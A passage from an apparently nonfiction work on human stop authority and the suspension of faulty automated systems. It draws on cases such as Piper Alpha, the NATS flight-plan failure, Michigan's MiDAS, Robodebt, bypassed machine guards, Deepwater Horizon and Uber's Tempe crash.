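A manager on Tartan or Claymore also had a strong reason to wait for instructions, because shutting down a platform was expensive. At its peak in 1979, Piper Alpha produced oil worth about $5 million a day. A manager who stopped production over what turned out to be a small fire would have had to explain the loss, just as the packer would have to explain a false stop.

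The company could have removed this difficulty by deciding in advance what should trigger a shutdown, but instead it slowed the decision. For example, it could have required managers to halt production without asking permission whenever they saw a serious fire on a connected platform or lost contact with it during an emergency. Lost contact would then have been a reason to stop, like the silence after a detonator on the Metropolitan Railway.

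### California's rule for refineries

Giving every worker the power to shut down a refinery could be dangerous, because operators have to carry out the steps in the right order. But if only a few people can make the decision, a worker who notices a leak may have no say in it. California adopted a compromise after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Under its rule, which took effect in October 2017, any employee may recommend that the operator in charge partly or completely shut down a unit because of a process safety hazard, and the operator may order the shutdown.

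As Perez notes, federal law gives a worker outside the control room only a right to refuse dangerous work. California's rule lets that worker pass what they know to someone who can act on it. It also gives the operator in charge clear grounds to refuse a manager who wants to keep the unit running. A similar power would have let people on the platforms neighbouring Piper Alpha act without waiting for word from shore.

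A recommendation is still much weaker than the authority to stop the process, because the operator may be busy, may believe a familiar explanation for the leak, or may worry about lost production as much as the manager does. A refinery could strengthen the rule by requiring the operator to answer each recommendation within a few minutes and record the reason for any refusal. If the operator didn't answer, the recommendation could go automatically to a second qualified operator. Toyota can let its line stop when a call goes unanswered, but this would be unwise in a refinery, where an unsupervised shutdown could itself cause an accident.

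### Britain's air traffic failure of August 2023

An automatic process may stop by itself and leave people the harder task of restarting it. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that prepares flight plans for UK air traffic controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan involved two places with the code DVL, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it.

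NATS's flight planning system shut itself down to avoid sending controllers false information, and its backup, which ran the same software, did the same. Both shut down within about 20 seconds, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority appointed. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour, compared with the 800 that the system typically processed in a busy period.

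The air traffic company NATS published a timed account of what followed. The system failed at 8:32 a.m. The engineers on site looked after many systems and did not have permission to fully restart this one by themselves. A specialist who had that permission was on call at home and tried to help remotely. At 10:12, the specialist and the senior engineer on site agreed that the specialist should come in. Road traffic was heavy, and the specialist arrived at 11:47.

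The restart then failed several times because the flight plan, which was valid but which the software could not process, was still in a queue. Whenever the connection resumed, the system received the plan again and shut down. At 12:39, a more senior NATS engineer contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which better understood how the queue and the system worked together. By 12:58, its staff had told NATS how to set the plan aside. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last flight restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

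Reserving the restart for an absent specialist therefore explains only part of the delay. If the engineers on site had been allowed to try a full restart, it would have failed for them too, but they would have learned this sooner and might have called the supplier earlier. NATS's staff followed the procedure of consulting one level of expert after another, and the people who knew the remedy came last. The CAA panel also found that no single person was accountable for managing the whole incident. Such a person might have skipped a level.

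NATS told the panel that keeping specialists on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. To pay for themselves, the extra staff would have to prevent a failure the size of the August 2023 one every four to nine years, and they would only have shortened that one. The panel accepted that year-round on-site cover might not be justified but saw a case for providing it in the busy summer months.

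Calling the supplier sooner would have cost far less. In its own investigation, NATS recommended setting a time limit or other criteria for asking a supplier for help, and keeping a list of suppliers' emergency contacts for all relevant engineers to use.

### How often people fail to stop, or stop without cause

Someone with clear authority to stop a process may still not use it. Pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project cited by Perez. They have the training and controls to break off, and a rule requires them to. But most unstable approaches probably end in a safe landing, and each one makes it easier to continue the next time. Breaking off also takes extra fuel and time. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. If the limits that define an unstable approach are too strict, airlines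 should revise them, because pilots can't rely on a rule they break 97% of the time to judge when a landing is truly dangerous.

Perez's study of AI incidents gives a broader but rougher estimate. Of the 972 cases in which nobody stopped the system, 340 (35%) had a stop available. In the rest, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority was missing. The exact share is uncertain because the two language models that classified the incidents gave the same answer only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, before Perez resolved their differences.

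Misuse of a stop control is easier to count than failure to use it, because a needless stop leaves a record and a decision not to press the button usually doesn't. In 2018, the English train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An organisation that looked only at such figures might restrict its alarms without knowing how often people already fail to use them when they should.

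Britain's railways have kept the alarm within every passenger's reach and punished misuse rather than restricting access. In 1933, the notice on the alarm handle explained how to stop the train and gave a £5 penalty for "improper use". It did not explain what counted as proper use, so it may also have deterred passengers who had a good reason to pull the handle. A better notice would give examples of emergencies and say that nobody will be fined for an honest mistake.

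## Giving people affected by automated decisions a way to halt them

Someone who loses unemployment benefits because of a program's mistake has no equivalent of the alarm handle on a train and must appeal, often weeks after the decision. A successful appeal corrects only that decision, so if the same fault is producing thousands of wrong decisions, somebody also has to suspend the system.

### Why appeals can leave a faulty system running

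Suppose that a benefits office uses software to make 10,000 decisions a year and gets 2,000 of them wrong. If 7% of the people it wronged appeal and all of them win, the office corrects 140 decisions. The other 1,860 stand, and the software makes another 2,000 mistakes the next year. (These figures are invented.)

In each appeal, a judge decides only whether the office treated one person correctly. Even a judge who has seen the same mistake fifty times may only have the power to correct the case at hand, and the office may find it cheaper to lose appeals than to repair the software. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law professor's study of software that detects welfare fraud, argues that individual hearings are vital but can't deal with harm on this scale.

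Appeals are also a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, so judges might overturn most of the decisions they see even if the software were usually right. Few appeals could mean that the decisions are good, or that the letters notifying people of them went to the wrong addresses. Officials who want to keep a system running can therefore explain away a bad record in the tribunals, which would be much harder to do with a high error rate in a random sample of all decisions.

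To suspend such a system, the office has to stop using it to make new decisions, stop acting on its past decisions (for instance, by pausing debt collection), and then review those decisions. The system also needs a safe state to fall back on. If the same software pays people's benefits, the office has to keep making those payments while it stops the accusations.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a thirty-year-old computer system with MiDAS, which cost $47 million. According to Gilman, the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. MiDAS searched the previous six years of claims for discrepancies.

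Many of these discrepancies were not real, because MiDAS spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lose the job and truthfully claim benefits for the second half (again, invented figures). MiDAS would count the wages as $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so this person would seem to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

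MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the account, and the agency didn't write or call to alert them. MiDAS recorded a finding of deliberate fraud against anyone who didn't reply. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding too late. More than 90% of calls to the agency's helpline went unanswered.

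The agency later reviewed all the findings that people had not appealed. It published the results in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, described in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). In another batch, 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency maintained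 that most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat.

Even a prompt appeal did not always stop the collection. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He appealed in time, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. On 30 September, three weeks after he filed a class action, the agency declared its finding void, and it later returned the money.

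The judges who heard appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings before them, according to an audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). One judge wrote that "the agency's evidence would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Gilman cites a newspaper report that the agency's managers complained about critical judges to a senior official of the hearing system, who then pressured those judges.

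Some of the agency's own staff also had doubts. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan on the evidence before any trial, describes how much control staff had over the program. A lawyer who led the policy unit testified to having advised, without effect, against the program's rules for finding fraud. It is unclear which director received the advice. The head of benefit collection had no power to stop collecting. The director who took over in April 2014 could change the system and received updates on it every week or two, but testified to having been unaware of any problems with it.

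In August 2015, after 22 months, the director had the automatic findings switched off because staff had warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. Gilman also credits pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. In September, the agency was still telling the US Labor Department that no rule prohibited the practice.

The errors had also brought in money. The state's fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Some of those penalties were presumably justified, but an agency that profits from its findings has little incentive to check them.

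The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could claim damages, the agency settled Bauserman's class action for $20 million. The former director and the lawyer won a separate case in 2023 because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). The most useful change for anyone accused today may come from an earlier settlement, in which the agency agreed to have staff review every potential fraud case and to delay collection during appeals (the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

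### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services began piloting the scheme later known as Robodebt in 2015 and added an online platform in September 2016, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. People's benefits depended on their income in each fortnight, but the department took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and demanded repayment if the result didn't match what they had reported.

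By November 2019, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them (The New Daily (2023)). There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's. Averaging could produce the right figure for someone with a steady income, but a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful even if the amount was right.

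In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned a possible need for new legislation. The proposal that then went to Cabinet did not mention any legal obstacle or how the department would use averaging, and a Royal Commission later found it misleading, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

People who appealed often won and escaped their debts, but the department went on sending the same demands to everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous rulings against averaging by the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. That tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The Royal Commission, quoted by The Canberra Times, found that the department rejected the rulings without appealing against them, which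 kept the legal question out of public view.

The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), yet it continued for almost three more years. The ministers and senior officials who could have stopped it did not. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal among the bodies that failed to hinder it, and describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

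Legal action finally forced the government to change the scheme. In 2019 the government cancelled the debt of one woman who had gone to the Federal Court, so a second woman's case had to take its place. That November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and the court declared the second woman's debt unlawful. The scheme formally ended in June 2020.

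The government agreed that year to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, and victims received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The scheme's total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion (The New Daily (2026)), more than the debts it unlawfully raised.

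The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. It also recommended that officials track important tribunal rulings, that the tribunal publish them, and that a public body audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. Published rulings would have made it harder for the agency to keep losing the same argument in private. A body that can only audit a system would still have to rely on someone else to stop it.

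### What rights people have

Several laws give people rights against automated decisions, but most of these rights concern a single person's case.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

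Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the EDPS notes that if a reviewer simply accepts a system's output, the decision is still automated in effect. But the person affected can rarely see what the reviewer did. Had Article 22 applied in Michigan, it might not have covered the 22,589 findings that also went to an investigator, even though the agency later reversed 44% of them.

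The EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to halt anything. The act also entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including the part the system played, but this doesn't suspend the decision. The act might not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

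The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as those for food delivery, goes further. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such decisions, and the company must reply within two weeks. It must also employ enough trained people with authority to override the system, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers. If it finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent this from happening again, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

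This connects individual complaints to the fault behind them, but the company evaluates itself. EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, its workers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

From January 2027, the US state of Colorado will give people a right to human review of certain adverse automated decisions. Like most of the European rights, it applies after the decision is made and covers one person's case.

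None of these laws lets the people affected suspend a system themselves. They can ask an authority to act, and a European data protection authority, for example, can ban an organisation from processing data. They can also go to court, but that took years in Michigan and Australia.

### A rule for suspending a system

A suspension rule would say in advance how many mistakes are too many. Suppose that an independent reviewer regularly examines 100 decisions chosen at random, and the agency must suspend the system if 10 or more are wrong. If *p* is the system's true error rate, the chance of finding exactly *k* wrong decisions is:

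C(100, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions from 100. The chance of a suspension is the sum of the results for every *k* from 10 to 100. The error rates below are invented.

| True error rate | Chance that one sample triggers a suspension |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |
| 20% | 99.8% |

A system with a 2% error rate would trigger the rule in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, while one with a 20% error rate would almost always trigger it. The rule is unreliable between these rates. If the reviewer took a new sample every month, a system with a 5% error rate would have a 29% chance of at least one suspension in a year. A sample of 400 with a threshold of 40 would distinguish a 5% error rate from a 15% one much more clearly, but would require four times as many reviews.

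A review of MiDAS would not have needed the larger sample. If reviewing a case took an hour, one person could have checked 100 of the system's findings in two and a half weeks and would probably have found more than 80 wrong.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as a wrong decision. Many people whom MiDAS labelled as fraudsters had been overpaid, so a reviewer who checked only for an overpayment would have upheld those fraud findings. A reviewer who checked only Robodebt's arithmetic would have found few mistakes, because the fault was in averaging people's income. Reviewers have to compare each decision with the law and the original evidence, such as payslips, and should reach their own conclusion before seeing the system's.

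An auditor general or ombudsman could draw the sample, but the agency and its supplier should not. The sample should come from a complete record of decisions, including those nobody appealed. The result should bind the head of the agency and the responsible minister. In both cases, people with the authority to stop the system left it running, so an advisory report might have changed little. Restarting the system should also require a new sample below the threshold.

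People affected by the decisions could have a way to start this process. For example, if a tribunal overturned five decisions for the same reason within a month, the reviewer would have to draw an extra sample within a week. The law could also require collection to pause automatically for anyone who appeals.

### Whether disputes could paralyse a useful service

Agencies might object that opponents could flood a system with complaints until it stopped. Even a justified suspension means that staff have to do the work by hand and people may wait longer for decisions. It can also let real fraud through. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment programmes during the pandemic. Michigan's agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS in that period, according to an audit reported by Bridge Michigan.

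But under this rule, complaints can only trigger a random sample, and even a thousand unfounded complaints would not raise the error rate found in it. To reduce false alarms, the reviewer could check a second sample before ordering a suspension, and collection could pause in the meantime. A system with a 5% error rate would fail both checks less than once in 1,000 times, while one with a 20% error rate would fail both more than 99% of the time.

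The suspension can also be narrow. Since August 2015, Michigan's agency has left fraud findings to trained staff, who contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Software can still flag suspicious claims for them. Organised criminals using stolen identities committed much of the theft during the pandemic, and averaging a laid-off worker's wages would not catch them.

Suspending the software does not reduce mistakes if staff would do no better. If staff wrongly decide 15% of cases and the software 10%, suspending it would lead to more mistakes. The reviewer should therefore test a sample of staff decisions in the same way before anyone sets the threshold. If both error rates are high, the agency should stop collecting disputed debts, whether staff or the software made the decision.

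## Keeping the functions in working order

An organisation can install a good stop button, appoint a capable overseer and write a sensible rule for suspending a system, then find a few years later that none of them works. They fail one at a time, usually without anyone deciding to give them up, and mostly for reasons that made sense to somebody.

### How a working protection disappears

Suppose the bottle line has a guard door with a switch that stops the forming machine whenever the door opens. A hinge bends, the door starts to rattle, and the switch stops the machine several times a shift although nobody has touched the door. One night, an operator with an order to finish tapes a magnet over the switch to keep the machine running. The operator means to remove it in the morning, but the morning shift is busy too, and the magnet stays. Because the rattling no longer stops the machine, nobody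 repairs the hinge.

The yearly test of the switch would reveal the magnet, but the factory postpones the test because it halts the line for two hours. Then the technician who ran the tests retires, and the factory leaves the post empty.

A change in the process can make a working safety function inadequate. In an invented example, a light barrier stops a machine when a hand breaks the beam, 40 centimetres from the moving parts. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second covers that distance in 0.25 seconds, and at first the machine stops in 0.2 seconds. After the factory speeds up production, stopping takes 0.4 seconds, so the hand reaches the parts while they are still moving. The barrier still works and would pass any test that checked only whether the machine stops. Knight Capital similarly lost its order counter when it changed the program without retesting it.

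### How common bypassing is

Inspectors for Germany's industrial accident insurers kept hearing of serious injuries on machines with disabled guards, but the accident statistics did not record such tampering. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, set out to estimate how often it happened in metalworking and why. Inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 companies concerned would have cost too much, so they used two questionnaires.

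For the first, 940 people estimated what share of protective devices in the companies they knew had a permanent or temporary bypass. About two-thirds of these people were inspectors or company safety specialists. The average estimate was almost 37%, though the company safety specialists' average was just under a third. For the second, inspectors completed a detailed form when they found a bypass on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out, which produced 202 cases.

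The often-quoted 37% is therefore an average of opinions rather than a count. The 202 cases can't supply a rate either, and they probably include too many bypasses that are easy to see. They are better evidence of how people bypass a guard and what happens next. Bypassing a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and in three-quarters of the cases it required no special tool or key. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so the problem wasn't confined to old equipment. When people bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left the bypass in place for normal automatic running in 69% of cases, although more than 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo.

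Saving time was the main motive, accounting for 43% of the reasons in the first questionnaire, counting pressure to work faster and produce more. In the second questionnaire, operators most often mentioned faster work and a better view of what the machine was doing. On roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where people had bypassed the protection for automatic running or setup, there was no safe way to do the job with it on. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the guard.

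Operators also rated the danger from the bypass lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). An operator who has reached past an open guard many times without injury comes to believe it is safe, much as staff learn to dismiss an alarm that is usually false. But 27 accidents and 13 near misses had happened on the 202 machines, though the bypass may not have caused all of them.

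A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered 839 responses between 2020 and 2022, mostly from safety specialists. DGUV is the umbrella body of the German accident insurers. On average, respondents estimated that 27% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, including 17% where it was bypassed only for certain tasks and 10% where it was bypassed permanently. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it exposes people who don't know about it.

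The figures of 37% and 27% don't show that bypassing fell, because the first covers protective devices in metalworking and the second covers machines in all industries. The newer estimate for wood and metal companies was 40% of machines, but that doesn't prove a lack of progress, because a machine with five guards counts as bypassed if only one of them is. Most respondents (57%) thought that bypassing had become rarer over the previous decade, but DGUV recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so they may not be typical.

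Respondents to the newer survey most often linked bypassing to clearing faults (63%), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%). About 45% said people often or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors, while 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' "huge influence". Managers probably do have some influence, but if machines are impossible to set up with the guards closed, workers will bypass the guards more often and managers will have more reason to tolerate it.

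Bypassed safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, according to an estimate reported in *GERMANY* (2022) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The true number could be quite different if accident records still seldom mention a bypass.

### What late tests and bypasses do to reliability

A protective function that fails while the process is running normally may give no sign of it until someone tests it or needs it. Engineers commonly estimate the average chance that it will fail when needed as:

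*P* ≈ *λ* × *T* ÷ 2

- *P* is the average probability that the function doesn't work at the moment of danger.
- *λ* is the dangerous failure rate, the average number of times a year that the function breaks in a way that would prevent it from working and that nobody notices. A fault that halts the machine doesn't count, because it reveals itself.
- *T* is the test interval, the number of years between tests.

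The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The formula works as long as *λ* × *T* is small, each test finds every fault, and someone repairs each fault immediately.

Suppose that the guard door's switch has 0.02 dangerous failures a year, or one in 50 years, and that once every two years someone opens the door while the machine is running. These figures are invented.

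| | Calculation | Chance of failure when needed | Someone opens the door and the machine keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests | 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 | 1% | Once in 200 years |
| Tests every five years | 0.02 × 5 ÷ 2 | About 5% | Once in 40 years |
| Yearly tests, with a bypass in place 5% of the time | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 | About 6% | Once in 34 years |

A bypass in place for 18 days a year therefore does slightly more harm than skipping four out of five tests, and more testing can't make up for it. If the factory tested the switch every month instead of every year but kept the bypass, the chance of failure would fall only from 6% to 5.1%.

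Even 6% is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that people open the door no more often during a bypass than at other times. The German surveys suggest people bypass guards mainly to clear faults and set up machines, when their hands are closest to the moving parts.

Tests also miss faults. If the yearly test can't detect 10% of dangerous faults, and nobody replaces the switch for ten years, the undetected faults raise the average chance of failure from 1% to about 1.9%. The hand brake test at Nantes was an extreme case because the air brakes were still on.

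Control Design describes safety systems that continuously send test pulses through an emergency stop device to check that it will respond. The pulses can reveal a wiring fault almost immediately, but they won't reveal a worn brake. To detect that, someone has to stop the machine and measure how long it takes to come to rest.

### The alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas and oil surged up from BP's Macondo well to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. Eleven people died, and the rig sank two days later.

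That July, the rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, testified that its alarm system had been "inhibited". A control panel would still show what the sensors detected, but no alarm would sound across the rig. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams had discovered this about a year earlier. He was told that managers "did not want people to wake up at 3 a.m." because of false alarms. He complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

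According to Fox News, Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that its alarms were in good condition and not bypassed, and that a person on the bridge decides when to sound the general alarm. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The report found no inhibited gas detectors except those being serviced. An inspection shows only how the detectors were set at the time, so it doesn't rule out a practice of inhibiting them at night.

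The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) partly supports both accounts. It found that some gas detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time of the explosions, and it cites the technician's testimony that inhibiting some of them was standard practice. It also confirms that the general alarm was manual by design, so somebody on the bridge would have had to sound it even if every detector had been working.

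The inhibited alarm may therefore have mattered less than the failure to act on the alarms that did work. Several gas alarms reached the bridge. Procedures required the crew to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors activated, but they did not. No one used the emergency shutdown for the engines either, which drew in air from near the drill floor and were a likely source of ignition. The detectors could not trigger this shutdown automatically, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure on when to use it. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that shutting down the engines as soon as the detectors found gas might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

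The rig had lost other protections over a longer period. One system was meant to cut the electrical power if ventilation protections failed and gas could reach a source of ignition. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran that way. The manufacturer's guidelines called for the blowout preventer, the seabed equipment meant to seal the well, to be inspected and certified every three to five years, but Transocean had not had it recertified for more than ten. In September 2009, auditors working for BP found that a panel in the drillers' cabin was displaying faults and an override that made its fire and gas detection inoperable, which the driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know.

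The crew held fire drills every week, on the same day and at the same time, and excused the drilling staff. They never practised abandoning the rig after a blowout. When one happened, the captain still did not know, after years of weekly drills, that he had the authority to disconnect the rig from the well, so he asked another manager for permission. The delay probably made no difference, since a colleague had already tried to disconnect and the signal had not left the control panel.

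### Uber's test car in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was a modified Volvo. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber had removed or restricted several protections, each for a different reason. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes them:

- **Volvo's emergency braking.** The Volvo could detect pedestrians and brake by itself, but this function switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.
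- **Uber's emergency braking.** Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the system detected an emergency, it therefore held back for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, and not merely to reduce the force of one.
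- **The second operator.** Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars.

Each change relied more heavily on the person in the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March, that person was streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it.

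The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when it detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements with each change, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then applied its one-second delay. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

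The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its operators or deal with their declining attention. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, which should have suggested that others were doing the same. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

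Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse, but almost any braking would have reduced the speed of the impact from 39 miles an hour.

After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict that had been its reason for switching off Volvo's braking. It changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command takes priority, so the two systems could run together. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put a second person back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

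### Remedies and what they cost

**Removing the cause of nuisance stops** should come first, because it takes away the reason for the bypass. Suppose the rattling door stops the bottle line for five minutes, three times a shift, over three shifts a day, and each lost minute costs 40 (invented figures). The stops cost 1,800 a day. The operator with the magnet saves the factory that money, so a manager may prefer not to notice. But a new door costing 10,000 would save the same amount and pay for itself in six days.

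Where people bypass a guard to set up a machine or clear a fault, the remedy is to give them a safe way to do that task. For example, the machine could move slowly with the door open while a worker holds down a button. It is cheapest to ask for such a mode when buying the machine, and the buyer should consult the people who will set it up and repair it. In more than half of the 202 German cases, the company had not taken those workers' wishes into account. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German newsletter on safety standards, likewise argues that manufacturers should reduce the incentive to bypass by paying more attention to what users need.

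**Time-limited bypass permits** are for cases where nobody can remove the cause immediately. The permit should state who asked for the bypass, why, when it ends and what protects people in the meantime, such as a colleague standing at the stop button. If the factory used four eight-hour permits a year, the guard would be off for about 0.4% of the time instead of 5%, and its chance of failing when needed would be about 1.4% instead of 6%. Ideally, the control system would restore the protection when the permit expires, without restarting the machine.

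Requiring permits for bypasses adds paperwork and waiting. If getting a permit takes an hour and making a bypass takes 12 minutes, people will skip the permit. Managers may also renew permits out of habit, so a second renewal should require either a repair date or a halt to production.

**Independent sign-off** means that someone not responsible for the day's output must approve the bypass. The line manager is a poor choice, since so many superiors in the German surveys knowingly tolerated bypasses. The factory will need a qualified person on call at night, and some jobs will have to wait for approval. It should apply the same rule to cutting a staff post. Uber removed a protection when it cut the second operator, just as it did when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking. A reviewer who saw both proposals together might have asked what would happen if the remaining operator looked away.

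**Live drills** should come at varying times, without warning, and require the people who would have to act to make decisions. The bridge crew on Deepwater Horizon, for example, could have worked through a list of simulated gas alarms and said when they would shut down the engines. Drills interrupt production, and fully shutting down a reactor can be dangerous, so a plant may have to use a simulator or test one part at a time. For an AI agent, staff could revoke a test copy's permissions and check whether all its tasks end. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop such systems.

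**Practice in manual operation** maintains the skills that Bainbridge warned would fade. If each of 12 operators ran the line by hand for half an hour a week, the factory would spend about 300 hours a year on it and probably produce some worse bottles. Offices need this practice too. Michigan's unemployment agency had few experienced fraud investigators left after MiDAS took over their work. An agency could keep a small share of cases for staff to decide from the beginning, and could also compare the software's error rate with theirs.

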